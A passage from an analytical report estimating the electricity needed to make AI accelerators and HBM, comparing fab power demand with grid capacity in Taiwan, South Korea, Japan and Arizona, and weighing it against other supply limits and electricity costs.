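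The chipmakers will pay about 80% of the first stage's grid costs, according to 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감]호남 반도체, 전력망 비용은 삼전·하닉 몫?*. The government hopes to cover part of their share.

Honam has a lot of solar power, but fabs also run at night. *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government has turned to nuclear expansion because demand is outpacing renewables. Jeong expects reactors started now to be ready between 2032 and 2035, several years after the first fabs are due. The cluster will also use electricity that KEPCO might otherwise send north to Yongin, so the two projects partly compete for the same supply.

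Lee Jong-ho, an engineer at Seoul National University, suggested that Gwangju specialise in optical chips and advanced packaging instead of building four memory fabs. That would take far less power, but it would not produce the memory wafers the government wants. An industry ministry official replied that the United States and China were expanding memory production aggressively and that Yongin alone would not be enough.

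Clean electricity is as scarce in South Korea as in Taiwan. Samsung's chip division reports that 26.2% of the electricity it uses worldwide is renewable. If its plants abroad use only renewable power, as TSMC's do by TSMC's accounting, the share at its South Korean plants is 12 to 16%. SK hynix told a seminar in August 2026 that it urgently needed more renewable supply, according to *SK하이닉스 "탈탄소, 개별기업만으론 한계"…ASML도 청정전력 강조* (권, 2026). Apple, Google and Microsoft also called for cleaner or more affordable electricity, but none announced that it would stop buying South Korean chips.

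### Japan

Japan's chip projects are small enough for their regional grids to supply, at least if the electricity-per-wafer figures used for TSMC and the memory makers apply to them. A leading-edge fab using 2,800 kWh per wafer needs an average of 38 MW for every 10,000 wafers it processes a month, and a memory fab using 1,400 kWh per wafer needs about 19 MW.

Micron makes memory, including HBM, in Hiroshima and plans to expand there. A plant processing 100,000 memory wafers a month would draw about 190 MW. The regional utility, Chugoku Electric, relies heavily on coal and gas. It restarted a reactor at Shimane in December 2024.

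TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, on the island of Kyushu, makes older kinds of chips. It would draw roughly 50 to 85 MW at its planned output of 55,000 wafers a month. TSMC has said it will make 3 nm chips in a second fab next door, which could draw more power even if it processes fewer wafers. Kyushu has four working nuclear reactors with about 4 GW of capacity in total, and so much solar power that its utility often tells solar farms to cut their output.

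Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, plans to begin mass production of 2 nm chips in Hokkaido in 2027. If it reached 25,000 wafers a month, it would need around 100 to 120 MW. Hokkaido's peak demand is only about 5 GW, and its power links to the main island are weak, so a fault could cause more trouble there than in Kyushu. The local utility hopes to restart a 0.9 GW reactor at Tomari in 2027.

Some Japanese regions advertise their power supply to chipmakers. Miyagi, in the north-east, is trying to attract SK hynix with land, electricity and water already arranged, according to 이 (2026), in *부지·전력·용수 준비 끝내놓고…'SK하닉에 러브콜' 日, 최태원 입만 쳐다본다*.

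### The United States

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, began volume production in late 2024 with a 4 nm process. Together, TSMC's sites outside Taiwan, including its older plants in China, used 2.84 TWh in 2025, an average of 324 MW, so the Arizona site averaged less than that. One fab processing 30,000 wafers a month would average about 115 MW.

In 2025 TSMC announced plans for six fabs in Arizona. If each processed 30,000 wafers a month, together they would draw an average of 0.7 GW at 2,800 kWh per wafer, or 0.9 GW at 3,500 kWh. That is about a tenth of the summer peak of Arizona Public Service (APS), the utility that supplies the site. APS will soon have to serve much larger new customers.

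In late 2025 Arizona Public Service (APS) had commitments to supply about 4.5 GW to large customers, most of them data centres, and requests for nearly 20 GW more. It planned a gas plant of up to 2 GW near Gila Bend, with the first units due around 2030, and depends on a new pipeline for more gas. Digital Today cites a forecast that US data-centre demand will rise from 42 GW in 2025 to 80 GW in 2035. All six of TSMC's Arizona fabs together would use less power than one of the biggest planned data-centre campuses.

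Competition from data centres could raise electricity prices for TSMC's Arizona fabs or delay a new substation. But TSMC arrived early, and a utility choosing between a fab and another data centre has good reason to favour the fab, because it brings more jobs and has strong political support. The later Arizona fabs also need to be near the first, while data centres can be built in many other places.

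### Moving production out of Taiwan

In the table, the South Korean figures are contracted or expected capacity, and the Taiwanese figure is Taipower's forecast for the whole industry. The figures for Japan and Arizona are estimates of average load, so a fair comparison would raise them somewhat. South Korea's current peak is calculated from Money Today's *Projected 70% Increase in Peak Power Demand by 2040* (2026) and the committee's forecast of 158 to 165 GW.

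| Region | Planned fab load | Current grid peak | Main obstacle | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10.7 GW | about 40 GW | Imported gas, local substations | 2030 |
| Yongin | 15 GW | 93–97 GW (national) | Long-distance lines | 2041 |
| Honam | 6.3 GW | Same grid as Yongin | Second line, power at night | First 3 GW from 2029 |
| Hiroshima | 0.2 GW per 100,000 wafers a month | about 10 GW | Reliance on coal and gas | Expansion around 2028 |
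| Kumamoto (first fab) | 0.05–0.085 GW | about 16 GW | None serious | Running |
| Hokkaido | 0.1 GW | about 5 GW | Small grid with weak links | From 2027 |
| Arizona (six fabs) | 0.7–0.9 GW | about 8.5 GW (APS) | Competition from data centres | After 2030 |

In January 2026, after Taiwan and the United States reached a tariff agreement, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, forecast that the United States would have 15% of the two countries' combined capacity for 5 nm and newer chips in 2030 and 20% in 2036. TSMC has said that its Arizona site, once fully built, will have about 30% of the company's capacity, but only for 2 nm and newer chips.

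Three Arizona fabs could plausibly be running by 2030. At 30,000 wafers a month each, they would use:

3 × 30,000 × 12 × 2,800 kWh ≈ 3.0 TWh a year

Taipower expects the chip industry's electricity use in Taiwan to grow by 28 TWh between 2026 and 2030. If TSMC would otherwise have built all three overseas fabs in Taiwan, growth would have been 31 TWh, so building them abroad avoids about a tenth of it. The reduction may be smaller, because Taipower presents the tariff agreement, alongside AI, as a reason for industrial growth in Taiwan.

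Moving a fab can ease power constraints because they are local, even though the fab still needs as much electricity. A 115 MW fab in Arizona has access to a nuclear station, pipeline gas and connections to neighbouring states, while the same fab in Taiwan adds to demand on an island that relies on gas delivered by tanker. For TSMC, the main benefit is protection against a year of power shortages in Taiwan.

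Making processors in the United States reduces AI accelerators' dependence on the grids of Taiwan and South Korea by less than the number of wafers suggests. Wafers made in Arizona have mostly gone to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and large packaging plants in Arizona are not due until around 2028. The processors also need HBM. SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana, but with memory dies from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho, the first of which is due to produce wafers in 2027. Until those fabs reach high volume, accelerators with processors made in the United States will depend mainly on South Korea's grid for their memory.

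## What doubling or tenfolding AI chip output would require

Making AI chips used about 2 TWh of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, and by late 2026 the rate was probably about 4 TWh a year. Doubling the late-2026 output would add 1.4% to Taiwan's electricity demand, and increasing it tenfold would add about 13%. Making ten times as much HBM would add as much as 8% to South Korea's demand. These results depend heavily on the starting figure, which nobody publishes, and on what is assumed to grow tenfold.

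### Chips, wafers or computing power

Chip output can double by one measure while barely changing by another. The research group Epoch AI estimates quarterly shipments from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, mostly from financial reports. The totals below are sums of the entries in its *AI Chip Production* (2026).

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
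| Chips | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2× |
| Rated power | 1.06 GW | 2.12 GW | 2.0× |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9× |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak speed of one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. This figure comes from specification sheets, so real programs may gain more or less.

Rated power is the best of the three measures for estimating fab electricity, because packages with more silicon and memory take more electricity to make and usually draw more power in use. In the central case, making an H100 takes 0.36 kWh per watt of rated power, compared with 0.38 for a B200 and 0.41 for a B300 (Blackwell Ultra). The number of chips is the worst measure, because the amount of silicon in each chip can change. NVIDIA shipped slightly fewer AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but most of the later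 ones had two processor dies instead of one.

Computing power can therefore grow faster than wafer production. If it keeps growing 2.9-fold each time rated power doubles, a tenfold increase in computing power takes about 4.5 times as much rated power and roughly 4.5 times as much fab electricity. Part of the 2025 gain will not recur, because it came from NVIDIA almost stopping shipments of the H20, a version of the H100 slowed down to meet US export rules. Excluding the H20 from the calculation raises the multiple to 5.4, so around five is a reasonable guess.

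The gain varies a lot between generations. An H100 has 3.2 times the computing power of an A100 and, by de Vries's figures, took 1.35 times as much electricity to make, so each kilowatt-hour in the fab bought 2.4 times as much computing. From the H100 to the B200 the improvement was only 1.4-fold. The B300 then lost most of that, since it has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but more memory, and takes 29% more electricity to make. (The extra memory has its own uses, such as running larger models on fewer chips, which this measure ignores.)

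Google's chips improved about as much over a longer period. Verheyden and Eeckhout calculate that a TPU v6e does 5.4 times as much work as a v4i on Google's real workloads, with 1.8 times the embodied carbon. Work per kilogram of embodied carbon therefore tripled in a little over four years. The computation used to train the largest models grew 677-fold in the same period. Matching that growth would have taken 126 times as many TPUs, even with the better design. The threefold gain is small next to that growth, although training one leading model is only part of the demand for chips.

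The scenarios below multiply the number of wafers, because a fab's electricity use depends on how many wafers it processes. Ten times the computing power would require roughly half of what the tenfold scenario shows.

### Counting up from the accelerators

Greenpeace has published the only total for the electricity used to make AI chips, which Katrin W. and colleagues put at 218 GWh in 2023 and 984 GWh in 2024.

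| GWh | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 83 | 376 |
| South Korea | 135 | 315 |
| Japan | – | 293 |
| Total | 218 | 984 |

De Vries started from advanced packaging, the tightest bottleneck in those years. According to Greenpeace's appendix, TSMC could package up to 156,000 CoWoS wafers in 2023 and 480,000 in 2024. De Vries set aside a tenth of that capacity for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, subtracted the wafers needed for products whose shipments analysts had estimated, and assigned the rest to the A100 in 2023 and the H200 in 2024.

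De Vries's method seems likely to overstate production because it multiplies each year's highest monthly capacity by twelve, although capacity roughly tripled during 2024. Any excess ends up in the H200 figure. But Epoch AI's estimates for the same products, which rely on revenue instead of packaging, give nearly the same totals, with 1.29 million chips in 2023 and 4.16 million in 2024, against de Vries's 1.25 million and 4.01 million. Epoch AI counts more H100s and fewer A100s in 2023, and fewer B200s in 2024.

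The split between countries is less reliable. De Vries assigned all the memory in the H200 and B200 to Micron's plant in Japan, because Micron had won orders for both. SK hynix was still supplying NVIDIA, so Japan's 293 GWh is probably too high and South Korea's 315 GWh too low.

The count omits Google and Amazon chips and a few smaller AMD products. Together, these made up more than a quarter of the total rated power of chips shipped in 2024 by the companies in Epoch AI's data, excluding Huawei.

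A fuller count for 2025 can start from Epoch AI's shipments, which come to 7.7 million chips with a combined rating of 5.5 GW in the first three quarters. Huawei's have to come out, because US export controls bar the company from using TSMC. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the other four companies shipped 9.6 million chips rated at 7.1 GW. For NVIDIA's, the central estimates give:

| NVIDIA chips in 2025 | Millions | kWh each | Processors (GWh) | Memory (GWh) |
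|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H20 | 1.36 | 250 | 100 | 240 |
| B200 | 1.65 | 450 | 260 | 480 |
| B300 | 1.30 | 580 | 200 | 550 |
| Total | 4.31 | | 560 | 1,270 |

That averages 0.40 kWh per rated watt. Applying the same rate and split to the other companies' 2.5 GW brings the total to 2.8 TWh, with about 0.9 TWh for processors in Taiwan and 2.0 TWh for memory, mostly in South Korea. The total is nearly three times Greenpeace's for 2024. Production grew, but a good part of the difference comes from wider coverage and higher estimates of electricity per memory wafer.

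Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips, which make up about a seventh of the 7.1 GW.

### Counting down from TSMC's electricity

The other approach starts from the 25.8 TWh that TSMC used in Taiwan in 2025 and asks what share went to AI. TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of its wafers, but it does publish a share of revenue. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. At 18%, the same share of the electricity would be:

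25.8 TWh × 0.18 ≈ 4.6 TWh

This is an upper bound for accelerators, because AI customers pay more per kilowatt-hour than other customers do. Part of that payment is for packaging, which uses much less electricity than making wafers. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* puts advanced packaging at slightly over 10% of TSMC's 2025 revenue. If we assume that eight of those percentage points came from accelerators, their wafers brought in only about 10% of revenue. The wafers also come from expensive processes. If we assume that they earn a quarter to a half more per kilowatt-hour than TSMC's average, AI's share of the electricity falls to 7 or 8%, or about 2 TWh.

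High-performance computing makes up a larger share of TSMC's revenue than AI accelerators do, but the category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. Its share was 58% in 2025 and 66% in the second quarter of 2026, according to VectorShift's *2026 Q2 summary* (2026). NVIDIA alone accounted for 19% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* (2026). That is about as much as TSMC attributes to accelerators from all its customers, so TSMC's definition must leave out many of NVIDIA's other products, some of which, such as network chips and CPUs, go into AI servers.

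The two methods give 0.9 and 2 TWh for Taiwan. Timing explains some of the gap. Fabs make a chip's dies four or five months before the finished chip ships, so with output doubling every year, they are making dies for about 30% more chips than are being delivered. Adjusting for this raises the lower estimate to between 1.1 and 1.2 TWh. Packaging and the silicon slabs under the dies could add another 0.4 TWh. The remaining 0.4 or 0.5 TWh may go into chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, or the price assumptions may be wrong.

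A baseline of 2 TWh for Taiwan in 2025, or 0.7% of the island's electricity, roughly fits both methods. The same timing correction gives about 2.5 TWh for HBM.

For late 2026, the share of wafers is a better starting point than revenue. AI chips account for almost 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output, and making them uses about 3.6 TWh a year. Blackwell's processors, made on the 5 nm family, add about 0.5 TWh if NVIDIA needs as many as in 2025. The total is about 4 TWh, twice the 2025 baseline. No similar wafer count is available for HBM, so the scenarios assume that the electricity used to make it also doubled, to 5 TWh.

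### Doubling and tenfolding

Each row in the table shows the increase over a starting figure. Percentages are of 2025 totals, 286 TWh for Taiwan and 596 TWh for South Korea. The South Korean rows overstate the country's load because they include all the memory, some of which Micron makes in Japan.

| Starting point | TWh a year | Doubling adds | Tenfolding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taiwan** | | | |
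| Greenpeace's count for 2024 | 0.38 | 0.4 TWh, 0.04 GW, 0.1% | 3.4 TWh, 0.4 GW, 1.2% |
| Baseline for 2025 | 2 | 2 TWh, 0.2 GW, 0.7% | 18 TWh, 2.1 GW, 6% |
| Rate in late 2026 | 4 | 4 TWh, 0.5 GW, 1.4% | 36 TWh, 4.1 GW, 13% |
| AI's share of 2025 revenue | 4.6 | 4.6 TWh, 0.5 GW, 1.6% | 42 TWh, 4.8 GW, 15% |
| A third of TSMC's use in Taiwan | 8.6 | 8.6 TWh, 1.0 GW, 3% | 77 TWh, 8.8 GW, 27% |
| **South Korea** | | | |
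| Greenpeace's 2024 count of memory | 0.61 | 0.6 TWh, 0.07 GW, 0.1% | 5.5 TWh, 0.6 GW, 0.9% |
| HBM in 2025 | 2.5 | 2.5 TWh, 0.3 GW, 0.4% | 23 TWh, 2.6 GW, 4% |
| HBM in late 2026 | 5 | 5 TWh, 0.6 GW, 0.8% | 45 TWh, 5.1 GW, 8% |
| HBM and server memory, late 2026 | 10 | 10 TWh, 1.1 GW, 1.7% | 90 TWh, 10.3 GW, 15% |

Doubling AI chip output would require little extra electricity from any starting point. Even in the most extreme row for Taiwan, it adds only 1 GW. The late-2026 figure of 4 TWh is less than half the amount by which the Taiwanese chip industry's electricity use grows in two years at its present rate.

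Estimates of the electricity needed for ten times the AI chip output vary widely with the starting figure. Greenpeace's 2024 count is too low a base for the end of 2026 because it leaves out several big designers and two years of rapid growth. Multiplying it by ten gives an increase that Taiwan would hardly notice. Assuming that AI already takes a third of TSMC's power would instead suggest a national emergency, but that share is about twice what the wafer shares support.

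A third could become realistic by about 2029. TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029, and its total revenue by close to 25% a year. If accelerators earned $22 billion in 2025 and grow by 57% a year from there, they will bring in almost half of TSMC's revenue in 2029. Output ten times larger than that could become realistic only in the 2030s.

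At the 55 to 58% annual growth in the same forecast, revenue multiplies nine- to tenfold in five years, so TSMC is in effect planning for ten times its 2024 AI revenue by 2029 or shortly after. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said on the same call that capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and still more at the node after that. These higher costs will push up the price of a wafer, so the number of wafers should grow more slowly than revenue.

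Wafer output for AI chips is therefore unlikely to reach ten times its late-2026 rate before the early 2030s. That increase would add 36 TWh to electricity demand in Taiwan, about 60% of the growth that Taipower already forecasts for the whole chip industry between 2026 and 2035.

The last row of the table is the least certain. It assumes, based on one example of a well-equipped server, that the ordinary memory in AI servers takes as much electricity to make as the HBM. If that is about right, Samsung and SK hynix already use more than a quarter of their electricity for AI, and a tenfold increase in output would take well over twice the electricity they now use for all their operations in South Korea.

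### What would change the result

The table varies one assumption at a time for Taiwan, starting from 4 TWh a year in late 2026.

| Assumption | Tenfolding adds |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 TWh |
| TSMC only meets its savings target for 2026–2030 | 33 TWh |
| 3 nm reaches twice its first-year efficiency | 26 TWh |
| Newer nodes take 20% more electricity per wafer | 44 TWh |
| AI takes over the rest of today's 3 nm output | 34 TWh |
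| Fabs abroad make 30% of the additional wafers | 25 TWh |
| Tenfold computing power instead of wafers | 16 TWh |

TSMC's new target is to save 7.5% of its electricity through measures adopted between 2026 and 2030, according to its sustainability report. Its target for mature processes is more ambitious. It plans to raise the efficiency of its 3 nm process from 1.5 times the first-year level to 2.0 times, which would cut electricity per layer by a quarter. This may take a while, since the company's goal for 2026 was only 1.4 times, below what it had achieved the year before.

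**Newer nodes.** Fabs have to start that learning again with each new process, which also has more layers. By the carbon-based estimates, a 3 nm wafer takes about 20% more energy than a 5 nm one, and in the table the next step is assumed to be as large. A denser process gives more computing per wafer, which would offset some of the increase.

An AI wafer that replaces a phone wafer on the same process adds almost nothing to a fab's electricity use. TSMC is already converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm and shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. But AI already takes most of the 3 nm output. The other 40% uses about 2.4 TWh a year, which is more than half of the extra electricity needed to double AI chip output but very little of what a tenfold increase would need. There is also little sign that TSMC's phone business is shrinking. Phones fell from 29% of its revenue in 2025 to 26% in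 the first quarter of 2026, but total revenue was much higher that quarter, so phone revenue was about $9 billion, as much as in an average quarter of 2025.

**Capacity abroad.** TSMC has moved up production at its second Arizona fab to the second half of 2027, has started building a third and is applying for permits for a fourth. According to StatementDog's summary of the January call, a significant share of future 2 nm capacity will be in the United States, but Taiwan will remain the main base. The table applies TSMC's own 30% figure for a finished Arizona site to all the growth, which makes it a high estimate.

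A tenfold increase in AI chip output would add about 16 TWh to Taiwan's annual electricity use, or 6% of the present total, if efficiency, displacement and overseas fabs all help. It would add 44 TWh, or 15%, if none of them helps and newer nodes take more electricity.

Memory per chip matters more for South Korea than any of this. A Rubin has 104 dies in its HBM stacks, counting the base dies, and Russell expects an average accelerator to have about 250 memory dies by 2030. If today's average is close to Rubin's, making ten times as many accelerators with 250 dies each would require 24 times as many HBM wafers as today. At 1,400 kWh per wafer, making those wafers would use about 120 TWh a year, a fifth of what South Korea generates.

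Buyers would presumably want fewer accelerators if each were that much larger, so the 120 TWh figure is more useful for showing how chip counts can mislead than as a forecast. Still, based on this figure, a tenfold increase could strain memory makers' power supply more than TSMC's.

### Greenpeace's range for 2030

Greenpeace projects that AI chipmaking will use 11.6 to 37.2 TWh in 2030. De Vries took wafer demand from three scenarios that the consulting firm McKinsey published in March 2024 and multiplied it by the electricity use per wafer from the 2024 count. Unlike that count, the projection includes flash memory for storage.

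| Scenario for 2030 | Processor wafers (millions) | Memory wafers (millions) | Flash wafers (millions) | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.2 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| Base | 2.4 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Ambitious | 3.6 | 21.0 | 7.9 | 37.2 |

The main report gives the lowest number of memory wafers as 4.5 million, but the 11.6 TWh matches the appendix's 7.1 million.

Katrin W. and colleagues describe the top of the range as a 170-fold increase on 2023. The arithmetic is right, but the 2023 figure covers two NVIDIA products and their HBM, while McKinsey's scenarios cover AI-related wafers in general, including ordinary memory and storage. For processors alone, the projection is 2.4 to 7.3 TWh, or 6 to 19 times the 2024 figure.

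At the late-2026 rate, AI accounts for about 1.3 million wafers a year of TSMC's 3 nm production, more than the 1.2 million processor wafers in McKinsey's conservative case for 2030. Ten times that rate would be about 14 million wafers a year, four times the ambitious case.

De Vries kept electricity per wafer constant because efficiency gains would roughly offset the extra electricity needed for more demanding nodes. That assumption is defensible, but the figures used may be too low. At 2,800 kWh per processor wafer and 1,400 kWh per memory or flash wafer, the same scenarios would require 16, 31 and 51 TWh. Memory and flash account for about four-fifths of Greenpeace's total in every scenario, so most of the electricity would be used outside Taiwan.

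### Fab power per gigawatt of accelerators

Data-centre companies announce their plans in gigawatts, and a gigawatt of H100s is 1.43 million chips. At 250 kWh each, making them takes 357 GWh, or a constant fab load of 41 MW over a year.

| Chip | Rated power | kWh to make | Fab power for 1 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, de Vries | 700 W | 201 | 33 MW |
| H100, central case | 700 W | 250 | 41 MW |
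| B200, de Vries | 1,200 W | 388 | 37 MW |
| B200, central case | 1,200 W | 450 | 43 MW |
| B300, central case | 1,400 W | 580 | 47 MW |

As a rule of thumb, shipping 1 GW of new accelerators every year takes 30 to 45 MW of continuous fab power, or slightly more for chips with as much memory as the B300. About a third of that power is used in Taiwan. A payback time of 15 days, or 4.1% of a year, corresponds to 41 MW, or 4.1% of a gigawatt. The low and high cases for the H100 widen the range to 24 to 72 MW.

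The power ratings here are Epoch AI's. Its rating for the B200 is 200 watts above the maximum NVIDIA gives for the B200 on its eight-chip board. With NVIDIA's rating, the central figure for a B200 would be 51 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because the servers, network and cooling also use electricity. A 1 GW data centre therefore holds about 0.5 GW of accelerators, and making them in a year takes about 15 to 23 MW of fab power.

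When an analyst asked how many wafers such a site needs, TSMC declined to say, explaining that an AI system now uses many kinds of chip together, according to VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary* (2025). Counting only the accelerators, half a gigawatt of B200s takes about 23,000 processor wafers and 87,000 memory wafers in the central case.

By the same rule, fabs would need far less power than the chips they make. Ten times the 2025 shipments would be 71 GW of accelerators a year. The fabs would need about 3 GW to make them, or 5 GW including packaging and the production that must run ahead of growing shipments. Data centres would need connections for about 140 GW of new equipment every year. That equipment would draw less on average, around 80 GW if the chips ran as they do at Jean Zay.

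All the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 needed a little over 10 GW, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips made in one year of tenfold output would need seven times that. If output then stopped growing, the fabs would still draw the same 3 to 5 GW, but the data centres would need another 80 GW each year until the first chips wore out.

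## Whether fab electricity would bind before other limits

Fab electricity is unlikely to limit the supply of AI chips before about 2030. In 2026 chipmakers were short of lithography scanners, packaging lines and memory, while TSMC could have paid many times its usual electricity price and still made a profit. A late power line could delay a particular fab, though, and a long interruption to Taiwan's fuel supply could stop most of the world's AI chip production.

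A resource limits growth only if it runs out before everything else, and if the companies that need it cannot buy more, use less or find a substitute in time. Suppose TSMC had enough scanners to make another 50,000 wafers a month and enough power to make another 80,000. Scanners would be the limit, and a new power station would not increase chip output.

### What chipmakers were short of in 2026

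EUV scanners come closest to meeting that test, because ASML is the only company that makes them. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In April 2026, ASML's finance chief expected the company to ship 60 standard (low-NA) scanners that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, RTÉ reported. By July, ASML (2026) was planning about 65 for 2026 and a 30% increase in capacity, to roughly 85, for 2027. It was also studying a further 30% increase for 2028.

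In October ASML said its planned capacity would still fall short of customers' demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that TSMC could get 38 of 88 scanners in 2027, when it needs about 45 (quoted in LaPedus, 2026, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

The number of scanners also limits how fast the electricity use of leading-edge fabs can grow. Suppose a new scanner averages 110 wafers an hour over the year, half the rated speed of ASML's NXE:3800E, to allow for downtime and slower exposures. If each wafer needs 25 EUV exposures, one scanner can support:

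110 × 730 hours a month ÷ 25 ≈ 3,200 wafers a month

At 2,800 kWh per wafer, a fab draws about 12 MW to make the wafers that one scanner can handle, including the power for all the other tools. TSMC's 38 scanners would therefore add about 0.5 GW of load once all were in full use. At Taiwanese prices, the electricity costs around $14 million a year per scanner, while the scanner itself can cost $300 million.

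Clean-room space is short too. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. The company has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide and has decided to build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a transcript of TSMC's October earnings call). Chipmakers can build more clean rooms in two or three years, so a shortage lasts longer than that only if demand keeps growing faster than they build.

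Advanced packaging was the tightest step in 2023 and 2024, and it still limits supply. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said about packaging capacity, "now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method, EMIB-T, because packaging done elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Packaging is therefore less likely than scanners to be a lasting limit, since other companies can supply it.

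Memory makers are expanding even faster than processor makers. ASML expected its memory-related system sales to grow by 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced processors, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Profits also suggest a shortage. Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 68%. Making more HBM requires more EUV scanners, so memory makers compete with TSMC for them.

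Power for data centres is the other limit that could plausibly bind first. Running a gigawatt of accelerators, with their servers and cooling, takes around fifty times as much power as making a gigawatt of them every year. Liu (2026) argues in *AI data centers face mounting power hurdles as Taiwan grid strain deepens* that access to electricity, as well as chips, increasingly determines how fast companies can deploy AI.

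TSMC disagrees that power is already the tighter limit. It sent a team to check construction and electricity supply at American data centres, and said in October that the feedback was good. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC still saw more demand than it could meet after allowing for data-centre power and customers' finances, and expected supply to be tighter in 2027. But TSMC's Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

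TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it also has a good reason to check that it is. It plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and would be left with idle fabs if customers could not power their chips. Wei also doesn't simply add up what customers ask for. He said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth".

If data centres ran short of power, their owners would order fewer chips and the fabs would need less electricity. A shortage of power for data centres is therefore more likely to relieve pressure on Taiwan's grid than add to it, except where the data centres are in Taiwan.

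None of these companies or analysts names the fabs' own electricity as the bottleneck. In October, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked TSMC how it allowed for possible constraints on its customers, listing data-centre power, funding, HBM, packaging, the insulating film in chip substrates, and lasers for networks. Chen did not list power for fabs. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but by October acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply.

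TSMC may still be worried about electricity. Its executives have little reason to advertise a weakness of the island where most of its fabs are, and its sustainability report lists power supply among the risks that a senior manager took to the board's audit and risk committee in 2025. But TSMC would be unlikely to build another 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan if it expected to run out of power there before 2030.

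### What electricity costs a chipmaker

The money TSMC reports saving through efficiency measures implies that it pays about NT$4.3 per kWh, a little above Taiwan's average price of NT$3.78. Applying that price to all the electricity it used in 2025, including at sites abroad, gives:

28.77 TWh × NT$4.3 per kWh ≈ NT$124 billion, or about US$3.9 billion

TSMC's revenue that year was $122 billion and its gross margin was 59.9%, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Electricity therefore cost about 3.2% of revenue and 8% of the cost of production. TSMC expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. If its electricity use grows by 12% and the price stays the same, electricity's share of revenue will fall to 2.5%.

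Doubling the electricity tariff would have lowered TSMC's 2025 gross margin from 59.9% to about 57%. In 2024 the investment bank Morgan Stanley calculated that a 25% increase would reduce TSMC's net profit margin by 0.7 percentage points, according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite Electricity Rate Hike, 'TSMC' Remains Unfazed*. That is consistent with electricity's 3.2% share of revenue, a quarter of which is 0.8 points before tax. Smaller chipmakers with cheaper products would have lost up to 1.2 points, but they don't make AI processors.

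The effect on the price of an accelerator would be tiny. The table uses the central estimates of the electricity needed to make each chip and assumes for simplicity that memory makers pay the same price for electricity as TSMC.

| | kWh to make | Cost of electricity | Cost if tariffs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 250 | $34 | $67 |
| B200 | 450 | $60 | $121 |
| Rubin | 590 | $79 | $159 |

The extra $60 is 0.2% of the price of a B200 that sells for $30,000. If Taiwan alone doubled its electricity price, the increase would be about $21, because most of the electricity is used to make memory elsewhere.

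TSMC could afford far more than a doubling of its electricity price. Its operating profit in 2025 was about $62 billion, or $2.15 for every kilowatt-hour it used, and it paid about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price could have risen roughly seventeenfold before erasing that profit, even if TSMC had passed none of the increase on to customers.

### Who gives way when power is short

Other industries cannot pay nearly as much for electricity. Suppose a steel mill uses 450 kWh to melt a tonne of scrap and makes a profit of $20 on it. Its profit is about 4 cents per kWh, so a price increase of 13 cents per kWh would turn that profit into a loss of nearly $40 a tonne. The mill would have to raise its prices, cut production or close, while TSMC's margin would fall only slightly.

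TrendForce expects rising electricity tariffs to affect Taiwan's industries unevenly. It cites Fitch's assessment that a 10% increase could widen the operating losses of petrochemical and textile companies, while chipmakers and most other technology firms could absorb it more easily. Steelmakers and retailers are also vulnerable because they have thin margins and use a lot of energy for what they earn.

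Everyone outside the chip industry uses about 242 TWh of electricity a year. Doubling AI chip output from its late-2026 rate would require diverting less than 2% of that to fabs, which a mild summer or a weak year for the steel industry could free up. A tenfold increase would require about 15%, and freeing up that much without new power stations would probably mean closing whole factories.

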